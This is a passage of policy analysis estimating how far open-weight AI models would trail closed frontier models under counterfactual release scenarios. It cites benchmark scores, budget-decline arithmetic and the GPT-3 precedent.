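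The loss would have been far larger if all the Chinese developers had kept their weights closed. In late May 2026, someone relying on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b instead would have had a model that scored 140.8, compared with 151.6 for Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's closed o3-mini had passed 140.8 in January 2025, so the open model would have been about 16 months behind the frontier, rather than the four to six months that Epoch measured. Google's Gemma 4, which Epoch did not score, might have narrowed the gap a little.

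Meta's Muse Spark Open would have improved matters in October 2026 if Meta had still published it. Meta and OpenAI released open models while Chinese competitors were doing the same, and Zuckerberg gave that competition as a reason. Without it, Meta and OpenAI might have published less, or they might have published more because they saw an opportunity in being the only suppliers.

If every large developer in both countries had withheld its weights, the public would have depended on universities, non-profits and small companies for open models. If the budget needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, an organisation with a hundredth of the original budget could match it in about four years, and one with a tenth could do so in about two. GPT-3 is the nearest real example, and people outside approved research groups waited nearly three years for an open-weight model that was clearly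 as good. Distillation would probably have shortened the wait for ordinary skills such as writing and programming, but less for hacking, because closed developers block many hacking requests.

Small models are a partial exception. Google and OpenAI have both published models that run on a good personal computer, so people who needed one would have had an alternative to Qwen, though probably a weaker one. Small models also cost less to train, so more of the organisations willing to give models away can afford to make them.
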